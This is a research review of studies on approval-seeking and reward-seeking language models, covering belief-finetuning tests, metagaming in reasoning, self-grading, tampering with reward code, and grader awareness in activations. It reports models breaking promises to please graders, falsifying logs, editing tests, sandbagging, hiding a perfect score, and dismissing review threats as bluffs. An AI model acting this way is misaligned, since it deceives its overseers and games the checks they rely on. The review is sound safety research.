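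Ordinary good behavior doesn't show which kind of agent produced it, because both kinds have reason to behave well. Smith says that the love of praise and the love of praiseworthiness often blend in a single action, and that people may not know how much each one moved them. Observers tend to judge these motives by how they already feel about the person, so those who dislike someone see vanity where others see virtue. Asking the agent about its motives may not help, since it may not know them, and an agent that seeks approval will give whichever answer it expects the judge to like.

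An agent acting from habit can also look like a target-seeker. If the assistant has always used exact figures, it may keep using them when the manager starts to prefer rounding, whatever the readers need. Researchers could check for this by changing the target without changing what the manager approves. For example, they could tell the assistant that readers now need sales in euros, but that the manager will approve reports in either currency. A target-seeker would switch to euros, while an assistant acting from habit would keep using the old currency.

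An agent that wants approval for its own sake (a terminal approval-seeker) and one that wants it for what it leads to (an instrumental one) look alike while the judge has power over them. To tell them apart, we need to keep the judge but change what approval leads to. Suppose the assistant learns that the manager will keep rating its reports, but that the ratings no longer affect whether the company retrains or replaces it. Only an assistant that wants the thumbs up for its own sake will keep pursuing it.

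The most serious problem is that an approval-seeker may recognize the test and behave like a target-seeker because it expects the testers to approve. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a model decides to side with users because graders will reward that choice. In another, a model identifies the grader's stated preference as a trap and follows OpenAI's leadership instead. Both transcripts were selected as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

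A test could be weaker if the agent recognizes it. For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to be either kind, a target-seeker passes 95% of the time, and an approval-seeker passes 95% of the time if it recognizes the test and 10% if it doesn't.

| Chance that an approval-seeker recognizes the test | Probability of a target-seeker after a pass | Probability of an approval-seeker after a failure |
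|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 55% | 81% |

When agents often recognize the test, a pass is almost no evidence against approval-seeking, but a failure is still fairly strong evidence for it. Repeating the test won't help much if an agent that recognizes it once will recognize it every time. Making the test harder to recognize would help more. One way is to change the agent's beliefs about its judge during training, so that the prompt doesn't have to mention what the judge prefers.

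## What happens when a model's beliefs about its grader are changed?

A model that seeks approval should behave differently once it believes its grader rewards something else. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a test of this. They led language models to believe the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted the opposite, then recorded whose preference the models followed. Partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 often followed the grader, and later versions did so more than earlier ones.

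### Stating the belief in the prompt

Stating new beliefs in a model's prompt would be the easiest way to change what it believes, but the model might not accept the beliefs in this study, which were false and often implausible, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops. Stating a conflict between the grader and users would also make it easier for the model to recognize the test.

Højmark and colleagues tried prompts anyway. When they ordered a model to please one party above all others, its behavior showed which party that was. Without such orders, an early and a late version of o3 both leaned toward the grader, but it was unclear which leaned more. When the user's message stated the preferences, the late version favored the grader over users by 69 percentage points and the early one by 56. When the preferences were instead stated in the instructions before the user's message,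 the early version favored the grader more. GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, was even less stable. It favored the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons, but after the prompt included a short label meant to make it think about the test, it leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

The researchers concluded that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't measure how much of it there is. One reason was that they expected reward-seeking to grow during training and the prompts didn't show it growing, which is a weak reason to reject a method. A better reason was that the version from late in training thought more about being tested and followed ordinary instructions less reliably, and either change could have hidden an increase. These reasons cast doubt on the prompts but don't confirm the method the researchers used instead.

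### Changing one belief at a time

Højmark and colleagues mainly used synthetic document finetuning, with generated documents including news articles, academic papers, company memos and question-and-answer threads. The documents described what each party prefers but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, because a model might simply copy that behavior. The team also left out the ordinary text that researchers usually mix in to keep a model from mentioning its new beliefs everywhere, since they wanted the beliefs to come up readily.

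The preferences concerned three choices in Python code that have no right answer: whether to build a list with a single expression, called a list comprehension, or a for-loop; whether to put text in single or double quotes; and whether a program should catch errors and carry on or stop when something goes wrong. The documents attributed these preferences to an automated OpenAI code grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The EU law was a comparison, because a model has little reason to take it into account when writing code.

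Højmark and colleagues took models they had already trained to please a particular party and, at first, used documents to teach each model only one party's preference. The models' behavior changed about as much whichever party the documents described, though it should have changed most when they described the party the model had been trained to please.

The cause was belief transfer. For instance, the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership assumed that the leadership shared the preference written into the EU law, reasoning that Sam Altman and the board required all code to comply with the law.

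Belief transfer may partly be a side effect of the finetuning, but it can also be a sensible inference for a model that only wants to help its users. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's blog, that thousands of documents about list comprehensions might just make a model think of them more often. So a model that starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them is not necessarily seeking approval.

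### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Contrastive synthetic document finetuning teaches a model about two parties that disagree. Researchers finetune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped. They then give both copies the same programming tasks.

| What the model does | Copy told that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops | Copy told that the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions |
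|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | Writes comprehensions | Writes loops |
| Follows users | Writes loops | Writes comprehensions |
| Ignores both | Writes what it usually writes | Writes what it usually writes |

A model that remembers what users want can no longer follow the grader in the belief that users want the same thing. Both copies also read about both styles, so any general tendency to think about comprehensions should affect them about equally.

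Take a feature such as using comprehensions. Let $p$ be how often it appears in code from the copy that believes the grader prefers it and the other party does not, and let $q$ be how often it appears in code from the copy with the opposite beliefs. The log-odds gap is

$$\text{gap} = \ln \frac{p}{1 - p} - \ln \frac{q}{1 - q}.$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the other party. If the feature appeared in $k$ of $n$ responses, Højmark and colleagues recorded its rate as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which keeps the logarithm finite when all or none of the responses have the feature.

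The effect is measured in log-odds because a plain difference in percentages can hide a strong effect. A model that already uses double quotes 96% of the time can increase that rate by at most four percentage points. Going from 96% to about 97.3% and going from 50% to 60% both multiply the odds by 1.5, so the two changes count equally.

Each copy of the model read about 9,200 documents once, half about each party. Højmark and colleagues gave the parties almost exactly equal amounts of text and described both in similarly positive or neutral terms.

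### Models with known loyalties

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait, because nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please. They put the open model gpt-oss-120b in a simulated workplace where users, graders and leadership made conflicting requests, and told it to please one of the three. They kept the runs in which it did, and had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own aim. Finetuning on the rewritten runs produced three models, each trying to please a different party.

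The method identified all three loyalties on short Python tasks. For example, when the grader and users disagreed, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used comprehensions. The method also worked on three more kinds of coding task for the models loyal to the grader and to leadership.

The method partly failed for the model loyal to users, which sided slightly with the grader on average on those three other kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, which the training had to overcome. The training was also less effective than the others. When asked whom it optimized for, the model named users 82% of the time, whereas the models loyal to the grader and to leadership named their own party 99% and 94% of the time. Compared with the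 original model, it had moved toward users on all four kinds of task.

These explanations are plausible, but a model trained to please users still looked slightly loyal to the grader, so a small gap in the grader's favor is weak evidence about whom a model is trying to please. Comparing two versions of the same model is more informative, because the original model's lean affects both.

### Four checkpoints of o3

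OpenAI supplied four checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make o3 more capable. None had received safety training. Højmark and colleagues finetuned 36 models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six ways to pair the four parties and two ways to assign the preferences. This gave 144 models in all.

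They tested these models on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten put the model in a morally difficult situation, such as writing code that files a safety report for an airline whose readings all exceed the legal limit. For these ten, they measured only the style of the code, not whether the model behaved well. They included these tasks because they expected ambiguous situations to make a model think more about how it was being graded.

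On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, whichever party the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less.

| Pairing | Probability that the average gap grew from the earliest to the latest checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Grader and users | Over 99.9% |
| Grader and leadership | Over 99.9% |
| Grader and EU law | Over 99.9% |
| Users and leadership | 62% |
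| Users and EU law | 98% |
| Leadership and EU law | 84% |

These comparisons suggest that training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, and not to every party the documents described. (The 98% means that the gap between users and the EU law very probably grew too, but by less.)

The trend varied across tasks. It was clear on the short Python tasks, and the probability of growth was above 95% in 20 of the 30 grader comparisons on the ten added tasks. On one set of ethical dilemmas, however, the probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 17%, so it probably shrank.

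The probabilities also don't account for chance differences between finetuning runs, only for the limited number of responses, and Højmark and colleagues ran each setting only once. They repeated one setting five times on a smaller model with an earlier version of the method. The five final rates were all between 82% and 86%, which is reassuring, although any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

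Later checkpoints also reasoned at greater length and mentioned the documents more often, which could explain why they sided with the grader more. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend when they compared responses of similar length. They also found it when they counted only responses that correctly recalled a party's preference, but on each of the ten added tasks, that left at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's responses. The trend appeared in plain percentages as well as in log-odds.

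### Breaking a promise

Quotation marks don't matter much, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

In the main test, the model has a coding task that it can finish only by using a restricted editing tool. To get access, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish it.

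| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues report these results only as percentages. The log-odds figures are a conversion of those percentages, without the small correction for rates of 0% and 100%. For the late checkpoint,

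$$\ln\frac{0.87}{0.13} - \ln\frac{0.09}{0.91} \approx 1.90 - (-2.31) \approx 4.2.$$

The odds that the late checkpoint broke its promise were about 68 times as high when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. For the early checkpoint, they were about twice as high.

The late checkpoint already broke promises at nearly the same rate before reading the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Learning that leadership demanded honesty made little difference while the grader rewarded finishing the task. When the grader rewarded honesty, the model usually kept its promise, even though it believed leadership wanted the task finished.

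In a second test, the model had to falsify regulatory reports or face bad consequences. Its beliefs about the grader again made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues tested honesty only at the earliest and latest checkpoints, and they compared the grader only with leadership, so these experiments lack the comparisons between other parties that make the coding-style results more convincing. The documents also described situations much like the promise test, which may have made the new beliefs unusually easy to recall.

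### Models trained to hack

Redwood Research provided two more models to test, one based on gpt-oss-120b and one on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both had learned through reinforcement learning to pass coding tests by changing the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in training these models, so testing them was a useful check on a method developed with other models.

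The table shows the difference in how often a model wrote comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three pairings that included the grader.

| Base model | Gap toward the grader before hacking training | Gap toward the grader after hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood Research had separately reported that gpt-oss-120b responded to the training faster and reasoned more openly about reward, which fits its larger increase. The gaps also generally grew on the other coding tasks. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise-breaking task, where the estimates were small or negative and very uncertain.

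The documents never mentioned changing test files, or any other hack these models had learned. Højmark and colleagues therefore infer that the models learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders and not just a set of tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov, who trained hacking models from the same two base models, concluded that theirs had mostly learned tricks. Both could be right, since a model can be more inclined to satisfy its grader and still rarely look for new ways to get reward. The result for gpt-oss-120b is much better evidence of a broad tendency than the result for Kimi K2.5, which still mostly ignored the grader's preference.

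### Does siding with the grader reveal a motive?

A target-seeker might also side with the grader if it thought the grader knew more than users about good code. Some of the documents encourage this view. In one, graders treat a comprehension as a sign of expertise.

Suppose a model wants to write good code and initially has no idea whether comprehensions or loops are better. It believes that the grader is right 90% of the time and users are right 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, the probability that comprehensions are better is

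$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79.$$

The model writes comprehensions, while its other copy, which believes the opposite about both parties, writes loops. The method would record a large gap in the grader's favor even though the model was using approval only as evidence. Reinforcement learning could also widen this gap by teaching the model that graders are usually right. Researchers could rule this out by varying how well informed the grader is while keeping its rewards the same.

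The honesty results are harder to explain this way. The model has made a promise and believes its developers demand honesty, and a grader's reward for secretly breaking rules is poor evidence that breaking them is right. The promise-breaking experiment is therefore the study's best evidence of approval-seeking, even though the coding-style experiments had better controls.

Weak recall raises another doubt. When the o3 checkpoints mentioned the documents in their reasoning, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference and almost never the other party's. A model that remembers only the grader's preference may assume that users share it, which is the belief transfer the method was designed to prevent. Counting only responses with correct recall does not solve this, because recalling either party's preference counted as correct.

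But selective recall may reflect what a model cares about. After training on documents about both parties, the leadership-pleasing model correctly said which style the EU law preferred only 27% of the time. When Højmark and colleagues trained it on the EU documents alone, it was right every time. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the one that leadership would like. So a model might forget what users want because it cares more about the grader, or the forgetting might come first and lead it to side with the grader. The study doesn't fully separate these explanations.

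**Side effects of finetuning** are a problem because the researchers tested finetuned copies but drew conclusions about the original models. The three models with known loyalties chose their own party's option about 70% of the time before finetuning on the documents, but only 37% to 46% of the time afterwards. They still chose it about three times as often as either other party's option. Side effects shared by both copies should largely cancel out when measuring the gap between them, but Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and finetuned models on a broad range of unrelated tasks.

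Jose and Stastny found a side effect that may be relevant to the honesty experiments. A model trained on their documents, which presented reward hacking as acceptable, became more likely to obstruct a system for monitoring it, even before any reinforcement learning. Increasing the amount of ordinary text in the mix did not prevent this. Documents about a grader that rewards covert rule-breaking might also change more than a model's beliefs about the grader, though documents about quotation marks seem less likely to.

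The documents could favor one party if its preferences are easier to believe than the others'. Højmark and colleagues had the early and late checkpoints rate the documents' realism on a 20-point scale. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, with similar drops for every party. This is some evidence that the documents about the grader did not become more convincing than the rest, but a model's ratings may not reflect how finetuning affects its beliefs.

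The range of tests also limits what the results can show. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, without the safety training that might have changed the outcome. Most of the tasks were short, and a model might act differently on a project lasting days. The study compared the grader with only three other parties, so it could have missed something that influenced the o3 checkpoints more, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

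Nobody appears to have published an independent replication as of early December 2026. The documents are public, so other researchers could repeat the experiments on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, but they would need OpenAI's checkpoints to repeat the ones on o3.

### What a null result would mean

If a new model showed no gap, it might not be seeking approval, or the method might have failed to change its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, and the same settings may not work on another model.

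The unmodified Kimi K2.5's small gap is hard to interpret. The gap averaged only two points on the short Python tasks, but Kimi is not an OpenAI model and may have little interest in an OpenAI grader or OpenAI's leadership. It also seldom used what it had read, mentioning the documents' claims about error handling in only about 1% of responses on the promise-breaking task.

A null result would be more informative if researchers also trained a copy of the model to please its grader. If the method found a large gap in the copy and none in the original, they would know the method could detect grader-pleasing in that model. They would also need to check that the original recalled both parties' preferences during the tasks, since a model can answer direct questions about the documents and still fail to recall them when writing code.

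A model might also realize that someone had planted its beliefs and hide its real preferences. Højmark and colleagues used other models to search about 80,000 responses for this kind of suspicion, then checked the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one response in which a model wondered whether the information about the grader was a distraction. The search could find only doubts that a model had written down. Future models may also be better at spotting false beliefs, particularly if developers train them to.

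A model may accept a belief without being much affected by it. The model that Jose and Stastny trained would defend its new view of reward hacking in a debate, but that view did not prevent it from becoming misaligned when it later learned to hack. Højmark and colleagues' method is less demanding, since the belief only has to affect what the model does next. But if the belief influences the model less than an ordinary belief would, the method may underestimate reward-seeking.

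### Terminal or instrumental?

The study can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants what approval leads to. An o3 checkpoint that breaks its promise in order to please the grader might want only the grader's approval, or it might be trying to avoid retraining so that it can pursue some other goal.

Researchers at Apollo have proposed extending the method to separate the two by changing what a model believes about the grader's power. In the sales example, both copies of the assistant would believe that the manager likes rising figures, but only one would believe that the manager's ratings decide whether the company replaces it. If that copy flattered the manager more than the other copy did, at least some of its approval-seeking would be instrumental.

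The documents would have to be precise about what the ratings do. If they said that nobody uses the ratings, an assistant that wants reward from training for its own sake might stop flattering too, because the ratings would no longer count as reward. It might be better to say that the ratings still train the assistant, but that the company will delete it afterwards however it is rated. The assistant could then still get reward but could not use it to protect its future. Researchers would also have to guess the assistant's long-term goal, because deletion matters less to an agent if other systems will keep pursuing its goal.

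Changing a model's beliefs about consequences can also have unintended effects. Apollo's researchers taught Kimi K2.5 that developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored too highly on a test, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. It sometimes did badly, but its reasoning showed it believed the developers had already removed the abilities and that it was no longer smart enough to do well.

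## What do reasoning, behaviour and internal activations show about current models?

Changing what a model believes about its grader requires training new copies of the model, which may differ from the original in other ways. Researchers can also study the existing model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, watching what it does when it can access its own grade, or examining its internal activations. Any of these methods can show that the model is keeping track of its grader, but it is harder to learn why from them.

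### Reasoning about the grader

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines metagaming as a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story its prompt tells. In one transcript, the prompt tells a late checkpoint of o3 not to use code for its intermediate calculations. The model considers whether anyone could tell if it did, decides that a monitor would see the code run, and concludes that it had better obey. It does the right thing, but it would lose its reason for doing so if it thought nobody was monitoring.

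A model can also metagame badly. It might recognize a safety test and then wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying a dangerous instruction.

Metagaming increased during the training run that made o3 more capable. The share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although developers did not train it on such tests. It never wrote this on hard engineering problems, but it metagamed more on those too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test that lets the model falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

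An approval-seeker has reason to think about its grader, but a target-seeker might too, to judge how far to trust a grade. So we need to know whether this reasoning changes what the model does, and in these tests it often didn't. In one test, the model fills in a private survey that affects its future powers, then has to give a copy to a safety board. As training went on, the model wrote more about who might be checking and what they might reward, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that they could not tell directly from what the model wrote why it misbehaved.

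The stakes also affected how much the model thought about evaluation. In a question-answering test, the prompt said either that a high score would block the model's deployment or that a low score would. Reasoning about evaluation increased significantly during training only when the prompt said a high score would block deployment. The model may therefore think about its evaluators most when it has both a reason to answer well and a reason not to.

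OpenAI then gave o3 safety training before releasing it. The table compares the last checkpoint before that training with the released model.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task that nobody could complete | 62.1% | 58.3% | — | — |
| Questions on which a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
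| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The apparent success in the logs may mean that the model learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it learned to stop writing about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell these apart.

Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers at OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with the coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. Those counts exclude any cases that the reviewers missed or that the model's wording obscured. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it, and researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic who reread the published transcripts doubts that they show metagaming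 at all.

Written reasoning doesn't reveal every case either. On tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So at least 7% of transcripts had such an action without written reasoning about graders.

### When a hint about reward contradicts an instruction

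A simpler test puts approval in direct conflict with the stated wish. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a prompt that gives the model an instruction but hints that breaking it, by answering with an odd number, will earn reward. The prompt includes no realistic story, so the model has little reason to wonder whether the scenario is real.

The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either an early checkpoint or the released model, however the researchers worded the instruction. But it ignored the same hint when they relabeled the reward as a cost or a loss, and as training went on, the model responded more to labels like "score" and "grade". These results count against an explanation the researchers considered, that the model was just reacting to a conspicuous detail. The late checkpoint also worked out a hint written in a notoriously unreadable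 programming language.

The researchers then told the model that following the hint would be misaligned and that they did not want it to do so. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint, even when the prompt made detection almost certain or included a warning that a person would read its reasoning after any violation. Some transcripts contain the conclusion that the threat of review was a bluff.

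This is good evidence that something close to approval was guiding the checkpoint, since the prompt stated what people wanted and the model did something else. But a target-seeker with a poor evidence model could behave the same way. According to a member of the team, the model often misbehaved after reasoning that its developer wanted to see whether it was cunning enough. If that reasoning was sincere, the model was trying to do what its developer wanted but had badly misread the evidence.

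Commenters on the post discussed why the model wanted approval. One argued that only a model close to wanting reward on the current task would behave this way, because a model with a hidden long-term plan would not reveal itself over an odd number. The team member replied that a model with a hidden plan might correctly expect no serious retraining for so small an offense. It might also have picked up a habit of going straight for reward, since nothing in its training so far had punished that. The team member concluded that "we can't tell what it is", but thought this model was probably not capable enough to pursue a hidden goal coherently over a long period.

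They also disagreed about the released o3, which followed the hint less. The commenter thought safety training had mostly taught the model to avoid such hacks for the right reasons. The team member thought the model had partly learned to recognize traps, and pointed out that it still hacks rewards in ordinary use.

### When the grade is within reach

In the toy environment, the model can only guess what will earn reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports what happened when Africa and Ting let two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, set their own. Their theory gives a simple reason to expect tampering. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of at most $r$ per step, tampering always earns 1, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. An agent that tampers at every step gets $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the highest total possible. An agent that works honestly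 for one step and then does as well as it can gets at most

$$r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

so it loses at least $1 - r$.

To test this, Africa and Ting trained the models for 500 rounds under three arrangements. The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive, solving single-digit arithmetic problems and summarizing news articles. Grade inflation is the average grade a model gives itself minus its measured accuracy.

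| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | What sets its reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score | — |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score | 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade | 0.92 |

On summaries, the self-grading Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control. Models in the honest arrangement were also overconfident, though they gained nothing from it, so control over the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation. Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because the right answer is clearer. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its grades and still do the task.

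The result fits the theory but is weak evidence about motive, because Africa and Ting trained with REINFORCE, which would make high grades more frequent whether or not the model understood their purpose. To distinguish this habit from approval-seeking, researchers could tell the trained model that low grades now earn reward and see whether it switches.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether a language model trained to game tasks would go on to tamper with its own reward. The model was trained on a series of increasingly serious ways to game a task, starting with political flattery. It was then given access to the code that computed its reward, which it had never practiced changing. It changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also altered tests that could have exposed the change. A comparison model without the earlier training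 never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. This new kind of tampering is hard to explain as a habit learned on one task, but it was rare and followed training designed to encourage it.

Newer models sometimes try to find out how they will be graded, even without such training. Højmark and colleagues report that the o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of samples on some tests. They also describe an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The model tried to uncover a task's hidden tests, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

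In another cited case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model seeking only the highest score would have submitted the correct answers, so Mythos was seeking approval from whoever might check as well as from the program that counted correct answers.

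### A planted motive

Nobody knows these models' true motives, so it is hard to tell which methods can find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this by planting a motive in a model and asking other people to discover it. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew that users would not want it.

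Researchers began with documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained a model to exploit 47 of the flaws. The model also began exploiting the other five, which it would not have done if it had learned only habits.

A further test used flaws the model had never encountered. The researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour some needless feature, such as blocks of code, and then asked it about a different article. The model tended to include the feature in its answer, and did so more often than when the report said that another group, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, favoured it. The original Haiku and a version that had only read the documents showed almost no such difference. This is strong evidence of approval-seeking, because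 the model changed its behaviour for one judge as soon as it learned what that judge favoured.

The researchers also trained the model to keep quiet about its motive. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what they were looking for. Three received a large sample of its training data, in which about one document in 10,000 described the flaws.

| Team | What it worked with | Researcher-hours until it found the documents |
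|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training data and the model's internals | 1.5 |
| 2 | Training data and the model's internals | 31 |
| 3 | Training data and conversations with the model | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Not found after more than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviors and looked at which features became active. One of these features was most active on the planted documents. Team 3 questioned the model until it produced some revealing phrases. The team would have found the documents by searching the data for those phrases, but it found them slightly sooner by following an unusual invented name that kept recurring in the data.

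Team 4 noticed strange behavior but identified fewer than 15% of the related habits and never found their cause. Without the training data, it couldn't rule out that developers had trained each habit into the model directly. Anyone outside a company who sees only a model's answers has the same difficulty telling a motive from a collection of habits.

Team 1's success is less impressive than it first appears. Marks and colleagues later found that searching the data by meaning with the same sentence ranked a planted document 20th, without using the model's internals. But the features also worked where that search failed, such as when the researchers had only a recipe with misplaced chocolate in it. Adding random noise to the model's activity was much less useful, exposing the secret less than 1% of the time.

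The planted documents explicitly stated the motive's basis, so there was evidence of it to find. A motive that arose during ordinary reinforcement learning might leave no such documents.

### Grader awareness in activations

Anthropic researchers have looked for signs of motives that nobody deliberately trained into the company's commercial models. They look in the models' activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes each piece of text. Since 2026, Anthropic has used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions. The translations can be wrong, and even an accurate one shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is acting on that concept.

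Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers signs of approval-seeking both in what the model wrote and in what it left unwritten. Early in training, the model sometimes wrote about an unnamed grader during computer tasks that mentioned no grading. When a user asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed, it speculated that the grader's clock might be set differently and did not ask the user what to do. Anthropic took such cases to imply that the model cared more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding, but found no clear examples in the final model.

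To look for references to graders that appear only in a model's activations, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, translated the activations at 50 random points in each into text, and had a Claude model judge whether any translation concerned a grader. In about 5% of episodes, at least one did, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Anthropic classified 0.5% of all episodes as exploitative, meaning that the model seemed to be adapting its behavior to game the grader.

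The 5% could easily be too low or too high. If a model represents its grader at 1% of the points in an episode, fifty random samples would catch this only about 39% of the time, since $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$. If the model never represents a grader but the method wrongly reports one at one point in a thousand, about 5% of episodes would still be flagged, since $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$, assuming the errors are independent. Other early experiments gave Anthropic some confidence that the signs were real, but it did not trust the method to give precise rates. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, adds that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

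Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a later analysis of another version of that model. Anthropic warns that this version differs from the final one in ways that could significantly change the results. Anthropic grouped coding environments by how easily a model could exploit an AI grader in them. Signs of grader awareness were more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Awareness in these environments also increased during training.

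Anthropic checked the translations against probes. To make a probe, researchers record a model's activations on two nearly identical prompts, such as one where an assistant writes code and one where it writes code for a grade, and subtract one set from the other. The result is a direction in the model's activations that should correspond to grading. Activations pointed further in that direction in the episodes where the translations mentioned graders. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped in the audit of the planted motive, did not reveal grader awareness here.

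Probes also let researchers do steering experiments, in which they suppress a direction while the model works and see what changes. When Anthropic suppressed grader awareness, the model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. It also earned less reward. The content of its solutions seemed to stay mostly the same, though Anthropic didn't measure this.

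This steering result is better evidence about motive than a translation is, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. The effect was mostly on presentation, where an approval-seeker can gain approval with the least effort. But the steering may have weakened the style itself as well as the model's awareness that someone was grading it. Two of the three directions came from prompts about exploiting an AI judge, one of which mentioned style, and the most specific direction reduced reward the most.

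Anthropic also edited training prompts to make them look more like real use. The same habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. So something else in the prompts must also encourage these habits, and they could be partly learned routines.

In a related experiment that comes close to removing the judge, Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's representation of being under evaluation. The model then behaved somewhat worse in simulated audits, deceiving people without prompting and leaving out important information more often. Some of its good behavior may therefore depend on believing that it is being tested. But the suppression also made its output worse in general, and suppressing unrelated directions had a similar though smaller effect.

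### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

Models can become more aware of graders during reinforcement learning. This awareness grew in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and in the activations of the Claude version that Anthropic analyzed, although the two companies use different training methods. In the belief-changing experiment, o3's actions also came to depend more on its grader during the same kind of training. Both companies found much less grader awareness in real use than in training or tests. A model's motives may therefore differ between the settings where developers measure them and those where people use it.

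They agree less about how common it is. In the Claude analysis, a monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the translations did. Anthropic found a similar disagreement when it measured awareness of being evaluated, where probes, translations and direct questions to the model were only weakly correlated. These methods may capture different parts of one thing, or some of them may be unreliable. The final Opus 4.8 model no longer wrote about graders openly, but the 5% figure is an average over training and may not describe that model, so we can't conclude that its reasoning about graders became hidden.

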